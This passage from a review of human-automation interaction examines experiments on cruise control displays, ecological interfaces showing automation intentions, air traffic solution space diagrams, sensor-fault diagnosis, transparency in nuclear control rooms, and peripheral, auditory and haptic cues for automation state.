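Seppelt and Lee's more detailed analysis of how drivers took over is also less favourable to the display. They sorted 163 interventions into eight groups by headway, time to collision, speeds and force of braking. In one group, drivers in traffic switched off the cruise control or braked an average of 9.4 seconds before a collision would have occurred, and 9 of the 11 interventions came from drivers with the display. This is the main evidence that the display encouraged people to act early. But the display had no significant effect on the overall proportion of safe and unsafe interventions (p =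 0.17), and most drivers in both conditions still waited until they had to act. In traffic, 34 of the 49 interventions with the display were in the unsafe groups, against 31 of 40 without it (counted from their table).

It is also unclear which part of the display helped. Drivers were told that the cruise control could brake at no more than 0.28 g and that the shape conveyed speed and distance. They were shown the reference lines but not told what the lines meant. Drivers with the display tended to brake at a headway of about 1.5 seconds however severe the failure was, and this was the headway they had been asked and paid to maintain. They also kept a more consistent headway when driving manually, when the cruise control's limit was irrelevant. They may have used the display mainly as a headway gauge, noticing that the shape had sunk below its line, and paid little attention to the braking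 limit. The experiment did not test a version of the display without the limit lines, so it cannot rule this out.

The display does not seem to have discouraged drivers from using the cruise control. Between failures, they used it about two thirds of the time with or without the display. In both groups, drivers used it less in the second half of a bad period than in the first, even though the failures in the two halves were equally severe. Their willingness to rely on the system recovered more slowly than its performance.

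### What the display cost in attention

To measure how much attention the drivers had to spare, Seppelt and Lee had them listen to messages about the price, quality and waiting time of three restaurants, then answer questions aloud. In rain, drivers with the display answered after an average of 2.86 seconds, compared with 4.06 seconds for those without it (p = 0.033). In traffic, the averages were 3.22 and 4.54 seconds, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Both groups got about 71% of the answers right.

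The display seems to have freed some mental capacity, probably because drivers had to do less work to judge the gap. But the restaurant task used only hearing and speech, and Seppelt and Lee chose it partly so that it would not compete with looking at the display. It therefore did not measure how long drivers took their eyes off the road. The screen was about 8° to the side of drivers' normal line of sight and 11° below it, so they had to look away from the road to see it in detail.

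The test had 44 failures in 20 minutes, far more than anyone would meet in an ordinary car. Seppelt and Lee suggest that this made the test conservative, because drivers who rarely see a failure rely on the system more and would have more to gain from the display. But the test may instead have overstated the display's benefit. Frequent failures gave these drivers a good reason to keep checking the screen, and after months of uneventful driving they might stop noticing it, just as the crew of the 747 did not notice the control wheel.

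### Why the display did not help in rain

In the rain drives, the lead car changed speed gently enough that the cruise control could easily have followed it. The failures came from the radar, which lost the lead car for between half a second and 5.27 seconds. The system then accelerated toward 55 mph because it detected nothing ahead.

Seppelt and Lee found no effect of the display on braking in these conditions, but with only 46 brake responses, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Many drivers had already turned the system off with the button, often when the rain was still light and the gap still large. Drivers with the display did this about as often as those without it. Both groups could see and hear the rain, so they did not need a display to know that conditions were poor.

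There is also reason to expect this part of the design to work badly, because the shape froze just as the car began to speed up, so the driver saw the comfortable gap of a few seconds earlier. The display had lost the same data as the cruise control and could not show what was happening. A frozen shape is also hard to tell from one that is still because the cars are keeping a steady distance. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading made matters worse by hiding the halting movement that would have revealed the failure. They suggested reducing the image's sharpness instead of its colour.

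### Continuous feedback against warnings

The 2006 study compared the display with no display. Seppelt and Lee defended this choice by arguing that production cars mostly showed fixed settings, such as the chosen speed and gap, which would not have changed during the drives. But nobody in the experiment received a warning, so the comparison cannot support their suggestion that informing drivers may be more effective than warning them. Warnings were a realistic alternative, and Lee, McGehee and colleagues studied how drivers performed with adaptive cruise control and different types of alert in *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies* (2008).

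The first of the 2019 study's two experiments compared continuous feedback with warnings. Seppelt and Lee reported that drivers with continuous feedback relied on the cruise control more appropriately and came to understand it better. This is better evidence for continuous displays than the 2006 result, but it does not show whether drivers would do even better with a continuous display and a warning together.

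The second experiment compared a visual display, an auditory one and a combination of the two, and the combination performed best. Sound can reach drivers who are looking at the road, which may explain part of the advantage. However, people may not want such sounds in their own vehicles. *Continuous auditory feedback on the status of adaptive cruise control, lane deviation* (Bazilinskyy, Larsson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the participating truck drivers generally preferred a silent cabin and did not find continuous sounds about cruise control status or headway useful.

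Seppelt's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, had already set out the reasoning behind these experiments. Drivers should rely on automation when it performs better than they would and take over when it performs worse, so they need to know its purpose, how it works and how well it is currently performing. A warning covers only current performance, and only once it has become a problem. Seppelt assessed both the drawbacks and the benefits of continuous visual and auditory feedback and concluded that it was a viable way to match drivers' trust to what the automation can do. As the 2019 study cautioned, though, the drawbacks vary with a display's complexity, so a designer cannot assume that the favourable restaurant results will apply to a busier display.

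### What made the display possible

Cruise control is unusually easy to display. The radar and speedometer continuously measure the gap and the two speeds, and simple mechanics is enough to calculate everything the shape shows from them, including the braking needed. The cruise control's maximum braking is also the same on every journey, so the designer can draw that limit once. Many other kinds of automation, including AI agents, have no such fixed limit.

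The limits of automatic steering are already harder to display. Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, tested 60 drivers with a system that followed the lane markings. Some saw a bar showing the system's confidence. The bar was full and green while the system detected both edges of the lane, and it turned yellow and shortened five seconds before a request to take over. A half-full bar corresponds to nothing visible outside the car, whereas a driver can check a headway of 1.5 seconds against the road ahead. Gaspar and colleagues concluded that re-engaging a disengaged driver is complex.

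Even in adaptive cruise control, only the braking limit is a fixed number. Rain makes the radar lose the car ahead more often and for longer, but the radar doesn't stop working at any particular amount of rain. Seppelt and Lee could therefore draw a line for braking but not for rain. They used a fading colour for rain instead, which gave drivers no boundary to watch.

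## Showing what automation intends and whether its data are sound

Seppelt and Lee's cruise control display showed drivers the gap and the closing speed, but not which car the system was following or what it would do next. In rain, the display and the cruise control also lost the same radar signal. Designers of ecological displays for automated systems have to solve both problems. The original ecological interface design method includes an analysis of the plant but not of the software that runs it, and every graphic designed with it depends on sensors that may be wrong.

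### What a description of the plant leaves out

Suppose an automatic controller begins to close one of the valves in DURESS. The display shows the pointer moving, the inflow bar shrinking and the line of the funnel changing slope, so the operator can see exactly how the water is affected. But the controller could be working toward a newly set lower volume, compensating for a drop in demand, or responding to a level sensor that reads too high. At first all three cases look much the same on the display, but only the faulty sensor requires the operator to step in.

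Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, describe the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the oncoming air. In both accidents, a faulty sensor activated MCAS needlessly. Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots that MCAS was active, and their operations manual did not mention it. Boeing had considered a light to indicate that MCAS had failed, but not one to indicate that it was active. Even the failure light might not have helped, since MCAS was responding to the faulty reading as designed.

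Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, pointed out that published work domain analyses had not explored how to represent automated components. They used the abstraction hierarchy to describe a camera and its automated components as separate systems. An autofocus mechanism, for example, has its own purpose (a sharp image of the subject), a process for measuring sharpness and a motor that moves the lens. A photographer who knows only the optics can see that the picture is blurred, but knowing how the autofocus measures sharpness would help explain why it keeps focusing on the fence in front of the subject.

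Mazaeva and Bisantz also analysed the camera with a decision ladder, which is more commonly used to analyse automation. A decision ladder sets out the steps from noticing a signal to carrying out an action, including identifying the system's state and choosing a goal. It shows how the automation's actions alternate with the user's, while the hierarchy shows which components the automation uses and what purposes they serve. They concluded that operators need the information in the hierarchy and that an analysis of control tasks alone would normally miss it.

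A designer can also keep a single hierarchy of the work and shade each function according to who performs it. In basket trading, for example, a program draws up a list of orders, but the trader decides how much of each financial product to hold. The purposes and governing principles at the top of the hierarchy therefore belong to the trader, and the program shares only the lower levels. A program that trades on trends by itself also takes over the aim of making a profit and the balance between gains and losses, while the trader remains responsible for obeying the law. The designer can compare the two diagrams to see where a trader is likely to lose track of what is happening, and so what the display has to add. Shading one hierarchy is quicker than building a second, but it records only that the program balances gains and losses, not how it does so.

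More recently, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* proposes combining ecological interface design with the Joint Control Framework, which describes how people and machines divide sensing, deciding and acting. Ecological interface design contributes the physical and intentional constraints on those activities. The paper also acknowledges that there is no general recipe yet for designing the interaction between people and automation.

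### Displaying intentions

An automated system's intention is the goal it is currently working toward and the means it is using to get there. Conventional automation software stores both explicitly. A process controller holds a target value and drives a particular valve, and an autopilot holds a selected altitude. The trend-following program might hold a rule to buy when a stock's 50-day average price rises above its 200-day average and a second indicator falls below 30. A display could show the gap between the two averages, so a trader could see a purchase coming days ahead. To display such an intention, the designer has to choose the right stored values and relate them to the purpose of the whole system.

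Furukawa and Parasuraman (2003), in *Supporting System-Centered View of Operators Through Ecological Interface Design*, argued that operators can deal with an unexpected situation if the display shows them the whole system, including the automation. They noted that little experimental evidence showed ecological displays improve how people work with automation, and ran two experiments, one in flight simulation. A later experiment on a partly automated process simulation compared a standard ecological display with one that also showed the automatic controllers' intentions: their goals, the means they were using and how these contributed to the overall goal. Participants performed significantly better with the second display. This comparison is more informative than most in the field because both groups had an ecological display of the process.

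*An Ecological Interface Design Approach to Human Supervision of a Robot Team* (Furukawa, 2007) applies the idea to a simulated game in which one person directs a team of robots to capture the other side's flag. The player can steer a robot by clicking points on the map or put it in one of two automatic modes. In "Rush and Back", the robot heads straight for the flag and returns home with it. In "Stop or Guard", it waits for an opponent to come within range, then tries to disable it.

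Furukawa added two graphics to the map. For an attacking robot, lines to the flag showed the course it would take, and two outer lines marked the strip on either side from which opponents could intercept it. For a guarding robot, a fan-shaped sector showed where it was likely to catch an opponent passing through, so gaps between sectors showed where the defence was open. The line to the flag shows the robot's intention, which the software can draw from its mode and destination. The sector shows what the robot can do, which is closer to an operating limit. The robots could leave their course on their own to avoid an obstacle or an opponent, so the plan shown by the line might change.

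Twenty-two people played five games each, and half of the players had the added graphics. Those players captured an average of 1.20 flags per game, compared with 0.75 for the others (p < 0.05). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they won, how many flags they lost or how long they took to finish. Furukawa tested eight measures and found a significant difference in only one, and with eight independent measures the chance of at least one false positive is about a third. That one measure is still relevant, because the aim of the game is to capture flags.

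How players used the graphics depended on how much they relied on the automation. Five of the 11 players who had the graphics attacked mainly in the automatic mode, and four of those five checked the strip along the robot's course. The other six planned every point of the route in advance and did not need the strip during play, although they said it had helped them develop their strategy in training. Eight of the ten players who posted guards used the sectors to space them. The graphics did no obvious harm to players who did not need them.

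### Seeing which headings and speeds are safe

An air traffic controller who gets advice from a computer needs to know whether following it would keep the aircraft apart. The solution space diagram lets the controller check this without knowing how the computer produced the advice. The diagram surrounds one aircraft on the radar screen. Each point in it represents a velocity, with the direction from the centre showing the heading and the distance showing the speed. Two circles mark the lowest and highest speeds the aircraft can fly, and a line runs from the centre to its current velocity. A red triangle covers all the velocities that would bring the aircraft into conflict with another.

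The position of the triangle follows from simple geometry. Subtracting the second aircraft's velocity from the first's gives the motion of the first as seen from the second. The two will come within the required separation R if this relative motion points at the second aircraft to within an angle α, where

sin α = R / d

and d is the present distance between them. All the relative motions within α of that direction form a wedge. Adding the second aircraft's velocity back moves the wedge to its place in the diagram, with its point at the second aircraft's own velocity.

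Suppose an aircraft is flying north at 240 knots. A second aircraft, 20 nautical miles further north and 20 to the east, is flying west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in five minutes. They are 28.3 miles apart and the required separation is 5 miles, so α is 10.2°. On its present heading, the first aircraft would have to slow below 167 knots or exceed 345 to avoid a conflict. If it can fly only between 200 and 290 knots, its whole range of speeds on that heading is inside the red triangle. It can instead turn at constant speed. Its motion relative to the second aircraft swings by half the angle of the turn, so a turn of just over 20.4° to either side is enough.

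A recommended speed and heading is also a single point in the diagram. If the computer recommends a 15° turn in this situation, the point is still in the red, so the controller can see that the turn would not avoid the conflict and reject it. If it recommends 25° to the right, the controller can see that the turn is safe and that 25° to the left would have worked too. The diagram does not show why the computer chose one safe option over another.

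Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visual Feedback*, tested how well novices read the diagram. They showed 24 engineering students still images of two aircraft for ten seconds each and asked them to press a key if the aircraft would collide. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. In half of the 36 images analysed, the aircraft would collide, and in the other half the aircraft would pass 7 miles apart. The results table lists 11 students with the diagram and 13 without, the only split that fits the published percentages and t-values. The abstract reverses these two numbers.

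| | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions detected | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Average time to detect a collision | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |
| Difficulty, from 0 to 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Viewing time on the first aircraft (where the diagram appeared) | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| Viewing time on the second aircraft | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| Viewing time on the paths ahead of the aircraft | 17.3% | 9.5% |

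All these differences were statistically significant except the one in false alarms (p = 0.617). The diagram always contained the right answer, so students who read it correctly should have made no errors. Eisma and colleagues traced many of the false alarms to one misreading. In six of the images without a collision, the line for the current velocity crossed the red triangle but ended beyond it. Only the end of the line represents the aircraft's velocity, and the part that crosses the triangle represents slower speeds on the same heading. These six images had the highest false alarm rates, and by the published figures they account for 21 of the 29 false alarms in the group with the diagram. Better instructions might have prevented most of these errors.

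The shift in attention is harder to correct by instruction. Students with the diagram spent about half as much time as the others looking at the second aircraft and at the paths ahead. This did not hurt their performance, because the diagram was never wrong. Eisma and colleagues warn that a viewer who neglects the rest of the screen may miss a collision if the diagram is based on bad data, though their experiment did not test this. They suggest more explicit advice with less clutter, or full automation where it is reliable enough. That conclusion follows for a yes-or-no question about two aircraft in a still picture, which a simple alarm could answer as well, but less clearly for a controller who has to choose a way out of a conflict, a task the experiment did not cover.

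### Catching a false reading

The diagram can be wrong because it depends on the other aircraft's reported position. In the example above, the second aircraft might report its position as 5 miles behind where it really is.

| | True position | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the first aircraft | 45° | 51° |
| Distance | 28.3 miles | 32.0 miles |
| Turn needed to the left | 20.4° | 5.3° |
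| Turn needed to the right | 20.4° | 30.7° |

With the false position, a left turn of 6° appears safe, but it would take the first aircraft across the path of the second, about 1.5 miles ahead of it. A computer that uses the same position would recommend the turn, and its advice would fall outside the red triangle. Comparing the advice with the diagram can't reveal the error if both depend on the same false position.

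The radar screen provides an independent check. The middle of the red triangle should point from the first aircraft toward the second. If radar shows the second aircraft at 45° but the triangle points toward 51°, one of the two sources is wrong. A 6° difference would be hard to see without a line for comparison, and harder still when a dozen aircraft each add a triangle.

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues tested this kind of check in 2017. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*, a summary of their study, explains that the radar screen used radar data while the solution space diagram used ADS-B, the positions that aircraft broadcast. In some scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position ahead of or behind its real one. Sixteen participants supervised a system that resolved conflicts automatically unless they vetoed its advice. Eight had a display that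 explicitly linked each aircraft on the radar screen to its zone in the diagram, and the other eight had to make the connection themselves. A diagnosis counted as successful if a participant, thinking aloud, identified the aircraft and explained the fault.

The links significantly improved diagnosis only when traffic was complex (p = 0.046). The researchers had expected the greatest benefit there, but the result was barely significant, and most other measures were inconclusive or went against their predictions. To avoid biasing the results, the researchers did not teach participants the most efficient way to use the links, and only three of the 16 discovered it.

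Participants with the links also did not reject correspondingly more of the faulty advice. Several of them used the links to find their own solutions and took control from the automation whether or not there was a fault. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues attribute this partly to the diagram, which shows every safe option and so makes people more likely to disagree with a system that recommends only one. This is a drawback where controllers need to act consistently. But choosing a different safe heading is not necessarily a mistake, and researchers cannot tell from counts of accepted and rejected advice whether someone has understood a fault.

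The same reasoning applies to DURESS, where a faulty sensor can imitate a leak. One equation, such as the mass balance, can show that something is wrong but not which term. To identify it, the operator needs other relations that share some of the equation's readings.

| Fault | Flows through the valves add up to the inflow | Mass balance holds | Speed of warming fits the indicated volume |
|---|---|---|---|
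| Leak from the reservoir | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inflow sensor reads too high | No | No | No, if the feedwater is colder |
| Level sensor drifts downward | Yes | No | No, once the error is large |

Each fault breaks a different set of relations, so which relations are broken points to the cause. A level sensor fault is the hardest to diagnose because it looks exactly like a leak until the indicated volume is so wrong that the water is warming noticeably more slowly than it should for that volume.

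This works only if the readings are independent. Suppose the designer saves money by leaving out the outflow meter and calculates the outflow as inflow minus the rise in level. The mass balance then holds on the display whatever happens in the reservoir. With an inflow of 8 units a second, a real outflow of 6 and a leak of 1.5, the display shows an outflow of 7.5 and a funnel that matches the level. An ecological display with too few sensors can therefore be worse than a plain one, because it presents a calculated value as if it confirmed the others. Reising and Sanderson, who studied the problem in a simulated pasteuriser, warned that minimal instrumentation may compromise failure diagnosis with an ecological display. Two sensors that share a cause of failure, such as a power supply or a calibration error, can also agree and both be wrong.

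Random noise is a different problem, which St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente examined in 2013. If the inflow, the outflow and the change in level each have an independent random error of about 0.2 units a second, the errors combine to about 0.35 in the mass balance. A leak of 1.5 still stands out, but a leak of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from the noise. Averaging about 50 readings would reduce the combined error to 0.05 and make the small leak detectable, but only after a delay. Averaging does not correct a sensor that always reads too high. A graphic that combines several noisy readings may also keep flickering between agreement and disagreement, and operators could learn to ignore the mismatch that should alert them.

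### Transparency in nuclear control rooms

Human factors researchers use "automation transparency" for the principle that people should be able to directly observe automation's responsibilities, goals and effects. Engineers in some other fields use the same word for technology that works so smoothly that its users do not notice it. Skraaning and colleagues call these "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency. They argue that hiding automation can be better, citing electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. MCAS was also meant to work unnoticed, and they speculate that this might have been safe if several sensors had been required to agree, maintenance had been better and the cockpit had been less overloaded.

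*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The first two made visible the automation that acts on individual components, including controllers, automatic programs, protections, and interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions are met). Crews appeared to benefit in both. In the third, the automation carried out the steps of operating procedures and separate "agent displays" showed its activity, but the benefits did not appear.

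Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to software agents. The experiments cannot show exactly what made the difference, because the third changed both the type of automation and the way the crews saw it. Either change could explain the result. An operator who looks at a valve can take in the state of its controller in the same glance if the two appear together, but has to divide attention between the plant and a separate display. Procedure automation also moves from one part of the plant to another, so there is no single component to show its state beside. Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment at Halden's simulator laboratory in which more information overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks.

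Tests of military decision aids have had similarly uneven results. Most used a model called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, which adds information in levels, from what the software is doing to why it is doing it and what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed these tests and found the best evidence for improvements in task performance and trust, though even these were inconsistent. Effects on workload were either weak or large for only some aspects of it, and effects on people's understanding of the situation were weak or absent. The displays also differed in what they showed at supposedly the same level, so it is hard to tell which information helped.

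Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency made people more accurate in deciding when to use automated advice, but that letting them choose the amount of information brought no further improvement. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave participants a simplified ship collision-avoidance task and an aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed the aid more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used. Showing an estimate of the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. People who know which features an aid uses can check for relevant ones it leaves out, but a confidence figure doesn't show them what to check.

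## Peripheral vision, sound and touch as channels for automation state

Operators in the nuclear simulator had to look directly at the agent displays, and participants in the ship task had to do the same with the confidence figures. Looking at such displays takes time away from other tasks. People can take in information through peripheral vision, hearing and touch while keeping their eyes on their work. But each of these channels carries far less information than text or a detailed graphic, so the designer has to choose which part of the automation state to send through it.

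### How much fits into each channel

Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues explain in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* that peripheral vision begins about 5° from the point where someone is looking. People detect movement there more easily than colour or shape. At 30° from the centre, they see green very poorly but can still make out yellow.

People can hear a sound wherever they are looking, and a designer can vary its pitch, loudness and rhythm. However, a listener who misses a brief tone cannot go back and check it. The wearer of a vibrating device can feel it whichever way they face, and it disturbs nobody else. Unlike light and sound, touch can also convey the automation's action through a shared control, as when a motor pushes on a steering wheel or a pedal.

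In *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009) measured how much information people could get from a single signal. Thirty engineering students checked sums on a screen. In half of the trials, a signal announced a second task, filling a simulated water tank. Either one of three circles flashed 6° above the sums, or one of three small vibrators buzzed against a finger. The signal's position showed which part of the water system needed attention, its pulse rate showed how important the task was (low, medium or high), and its length showed whether the task would be short or long.

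The students noticed 99.2% of both the flashes and the vibrations, compared with 83.3% of the exclamation marks that an existing system used. They read the position correctly 95.1% of the time, the importance 88.2% and the length 83.1%, but got all three right only 70.7% of the time. That is very close to the 69.7% (0.951 × 0.882 × 0.831) expected if the errors were independent, so each extra property makes the complete message less reliable. Adding a fourth that people read correctly 85% of the time would lower the rate to about 60%.

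Most of the students' wrong decisions about switching tasks came from misreading a signal they had noticed. Noticing a change without knowing what it means is a common way for peripheral displays to fail, and a brighter or stronger signal does not fix it.

Adding more positions to a tactile display has limited benefit because people become worse at telling them apart. In *Tactile Stimulation of the Human Head for Information Display*, Gilliland and Schlegel (1994) tapped participants lightly on the head. Participants could detect every tap, but their accuracy in locating it fell from 93% with six possible sites to 47% with 12.

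Hameed and colleagues' signals could convey 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 messages. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a 2004 Boeing report quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). A flash or vibration is therefore a poor way to name the mode, but it can signal that the mode has changed, and perhaps which group the new mode belongs to. The pilot can then read the label with central vision.

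### Detecting mode changes in a flight simulator

Flight decks already have a signal of this kind. When the mode changes, a green box briefly appears around the label, but pilots miss 30 to 40% of changes, according to the same Boeing report.

In 2001, Nikolic and Sarter published an experiment that compared the standard indicator with two signals designed for peripheral vision. As Sarter describes it, instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator with two monitors. Their flying tasks ranged from none, with the autopilot engaged, to managing the automation. They also had to detect uncommanded mode changes and other events such as nearby traffic, sometimes both at once. One of the new displays was a more conspicuous version of the standard indicator, and the other was a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. The hue of the signal distinguished two kinds of mode change.

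With either peripheral display, pilots detected more of the mode changes and responded faster than with the standard indicator. They performed the other visual tasks, tracking the flight path and spotting traffic, equally well with all three displays. Pilots misidentified only one of the 576 mode changes that occurred with the two peripheral displays. This figure somewhat overstates how well the displays worked, because it does not count the changes pilots missed, and they still missed a considerable number. Pilots could also glance at the signal once it had caught their attention, so the result does not prove that they could tell the hues apart with peripheral vision.

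Sklar and Sarter ran a similar experiment with vibration. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that a third of the pilots had only visual cues, a third had only a small vibrator on the wrist, and a third had both. Those with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while the others noticed nearly all of them. The pilots with vibrators also usually responded about a second faster, and in one case they took two seconds instead of five.

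The advantage of touch was greatest when the pilots were busiest. But the vibrations came from the inside or the outside of the wrist depending on the type of change, and pilots misread 7 of 168 (about 4%), compared with 0.2% for the coloured lights. They also sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm, for example to move the controls. In these two experiments, touch was better than light at attracting attention but worse at indicating what had happened.

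In a follow-up study, Orr, Nikolic and Sarter found one reason pilots miss peripheral lights. Detection dropped significantly when the light appeared against a moving background with objects of a similar colour, which are roughly the conditions on most modern flight decks. This is a form of masking, in which other signals hide the one that matters. A designer who tests a light on a plain screen will overestimate how well it works in the cockpit.

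Making the signal stronger has a drawback, which Imbert and colleagues measured with 30 air traffic control specialists, most of them engineers. The specialists guided one aircraft along a route on a large radar screen and clicked on any other aircraft that displayed an alert. The alerts came in five designs and appeared more than 15° from the guided aircraft.

| Alert | Noticed | Effect on the main task |
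|---|---|---|
| Orange-red text | Less effective, sometimes missed | Not intrusive |
| Blinking text | Less effective, sometimes missed | Not intrusive |
| Four yellow chevrons moving outwards around the aircraft | Faster, never missed | No added cost |
| Rest of the screen darkens, then the aircraft shakes | Faster, never missed | Worse performance |
| Rings closing in on the aircraft | Faster, never missed | Worse performance |

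Both text alerts were already in operational use, and the blinking one warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close. The moving chevrons were the best compromise. The last three designs would have seemed about equal if the experiment had measured only detection.

People can also miss a change in plain view, which is called change blindness. It is most likely when nothing draws the eye to the change. Normally the change produces a flicker or movement that draws the eye, but if another movement or an interruption hides that signal, people may miss even a large change. People can miss changes in vibration in the same way.

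A very slow change produces almost no flicker. While the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 was using up most of its range, the control wheel turned at about a third of a degree per second, which was probably too slow to attract anyone's attention. A display can make a slow variable noticeable by showing its value as movement or flashing, so that a large value keeps producing movement even when it is hardly changing.

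### A light bar for airspeed

In 1968, Hasbrook and Young tested peripheral cues for bank angle with 20 airline-rated pilots in a Boeing 720 simulator. According to the abstract in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, the cues improved control of bank during instrument approaches and shortened recovery from unusual attitudes. No pilot corrected in the wrong direction, and the researchers thought the cues could safely replace a failed attitude indicator in an emergency. The captain of the 747 might have benefited from such a display. Sarter noted that flight decks had since lost some of their few peripheral and tactile cues, without any thorough study of the effects.

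Caron, van Paassen and colleagues (2025), in *Peripheral airspeed indication for manual approach*, describe a recent design from Delft University of Technology. A pilot who lands by eye has to keep looking back and forth between the runway and the airspeed indicator. The Delft team mounted strips of inexpensive LEDs along both sides of a simulator cockpit, starting 30° from straight ahead, to indicate how far the speed was from its target. They considered three signals:

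- blocks of light that stream along the strip, faster for larger errors
- a steady block at the front or back of the strip that brightens with the error
- an arrow, formed by light that fades along the strip, that also brightens with the error

In each case, the signal grows with the square of the error, so tripling the error makes the signal nine times as strong. The direction of the light indicates whether to speed up or slow down. The light is green and turns red when the speed exceeds its limits. Pilots can manage without seeing the hue because movement or brightness conveys the size of the error, though green is an odd choice for a strip that begins at 30°.

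A test pilot who tried an early version recommended that the bar stay dark at the correct speed. He also considered flying too slowly more dangerous than flying too fast. The team therefore set the light to come on as soon as the aircraft was too slow, but only once it was more than 3 knots too fast. This avoids unnecessary light in the cockpit, but a failed bar looks the same as one indicating the correct speed. The bar is also not quite a continuous display, because it does not distinguish between speeds within the 3-knot margin.

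The results appeared later in a master's thesis by Caron (2025), *Peripheral airspeed indication for manual visual approach*. Twenty-four general aviation pilots flew approaches with and without the bar, under low and high workload. With the bar, they spent less time outside the target speed range, spent more time looking out of the window, and reported less workload. They followed the glide path just as accurately. Their overspeed errors increased slightly, perhaps because, with the 3-knot margin, flying slightly fast was the surest way to keep the light off.

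In a simulated wind shear, an abrupt change in the wind, the bar had no significant effect on performance or on where the pilots looked. Caron suggests that the bar's benefit is limited when conditions change very quickly. The team chose the number of pilots to detect medium-sized effects, so the experiment may have missed a small benefit.

The bar displayed the pilot's own speed error, not automation state, but a similar strip could show how much of its range an autopilot has used. If the strip's brightness had followed the square of the 747's wheel angle, as the Delft signals follow the square of the speed error, it would have increased about eightfold as the wheel turned from 7° to 20°. The captain might still not have noticed, since he also missed the attitude indicator.

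### Continuous sound in the operating theatre

Anaesthetists already monitor patients by ear. A pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in the blood, beeps with every heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen level falls. An anaesthetist who is looking at the patient or preparing a drug can hear the level start to fall before it is low enough to trigger an alarm.

Watson and Sanderson extended this idea to breathing in 2004. They turned data from a simulated patient into continuous sound, a technique called sonification. The sound followed each breath, with loudness representing the volume of air and pitch representing the carbon dioxide breathed out. Their first experiment established a sound that worked. The second found that people with relevant expertise used it better, and that some of the apparent differences between sounds came from how readily participants reported a change.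 In the third, anaesthetists monitored the patient while working on another task. With the sound, they stayed well aware of the patient's condition and did better on the other task than when they had to watch a screen.

This is some of the more direct evidence that a continuous peripheral display can keep experts informed while they work on something else. However, anaesthetists are especially suited to such displays because they have years of practice listening to a patient's heartbeat, and everyone in the operating theatre has a reason to put up with the noise. Truck drivers, by contrast, preferred silence to continuous sounds about their cruise control, even though combining sound and vision had worked best for the drivers in Seppelt and Lee's simulator.

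Continuous sound also depends on habituation, the gradual weakening of a person's response to a stimulus that keeps repeating without consequence. Habituation lets an anaesthetist ignore a steady beep and concentrate on something else. An abrupt change in the beep then stands out, but a slow drift in pitch may not, because most people are much better at comparing two tones in quick succession than at recognising a single pitch. The listener gets used to each slightly lower tone in turn.

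A louder tone of similar pitch can also mask a soft one, as can an alarm, and alarms are most likely to sound when the patient is in trouble. One remedy is to give each variable its own pitch range, but this limits how many variables can share a room. Conversation also uses the auditory channel. Listening tasks may also delay responses to interruptions. In a study by Latorella that Sarter cites, people were significantly slower to acknowledge an interruption during auditory tasks than during visual ones.

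### Feeling the automation through the controls

In haptic shared control, a driver and a machine operate the same steering wheel or pedal at the same time. For lane keeping, a motor turns the wheel gently toward the centre of the lane. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and how strongly, and can overrule it by pushing harder. Because both hands are already on the wheel, the driver gets this information without looking. As early as 1966, Fenton built a control stick with a small "finger" that protruded from its top to signal the distance to the car ahead.

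A force on the controls can convey direction and strength, but not the reason for the force. De Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues, in *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, worked on a side stick that warns pilots by touch when the aircraft nears the edge of its flight envelope, the range of speeds, loads and angles in which it can safely fly. Pilots may feel the stick push back without knowing which limit they are approaching, so they proposed drawing the limits on the main flight display. *Supplementing haptic feedback through the visual display of flight envelope boundaries* reports a simulator test with 15 Airbus pilots and an instructor. The participants preferred the new display. It did not clearly improve performance, although the aircraft spent slightly less time outside the envelope. All the flights included the haptic feedback,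 so the test does not show whether the force or the drawing is more useful.

In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, De Winter and Dodou argue against continuous haptic guidance altogether. They accept that it makes routine driving more accurate and less demanding, but they worry about what happens when it fails or is wrong. In one experiment, guidance led to more collisions because it did not steer around objects in the middle of the path. They also expect drivers to come to depend on it, and cite a study in which people practised moving a lever to a target they could not see. Those who had a physical stop at the target in 83% of the practice trials were less accurate without it, particularly the next day, than those who had the stop less and less often as practice went on.

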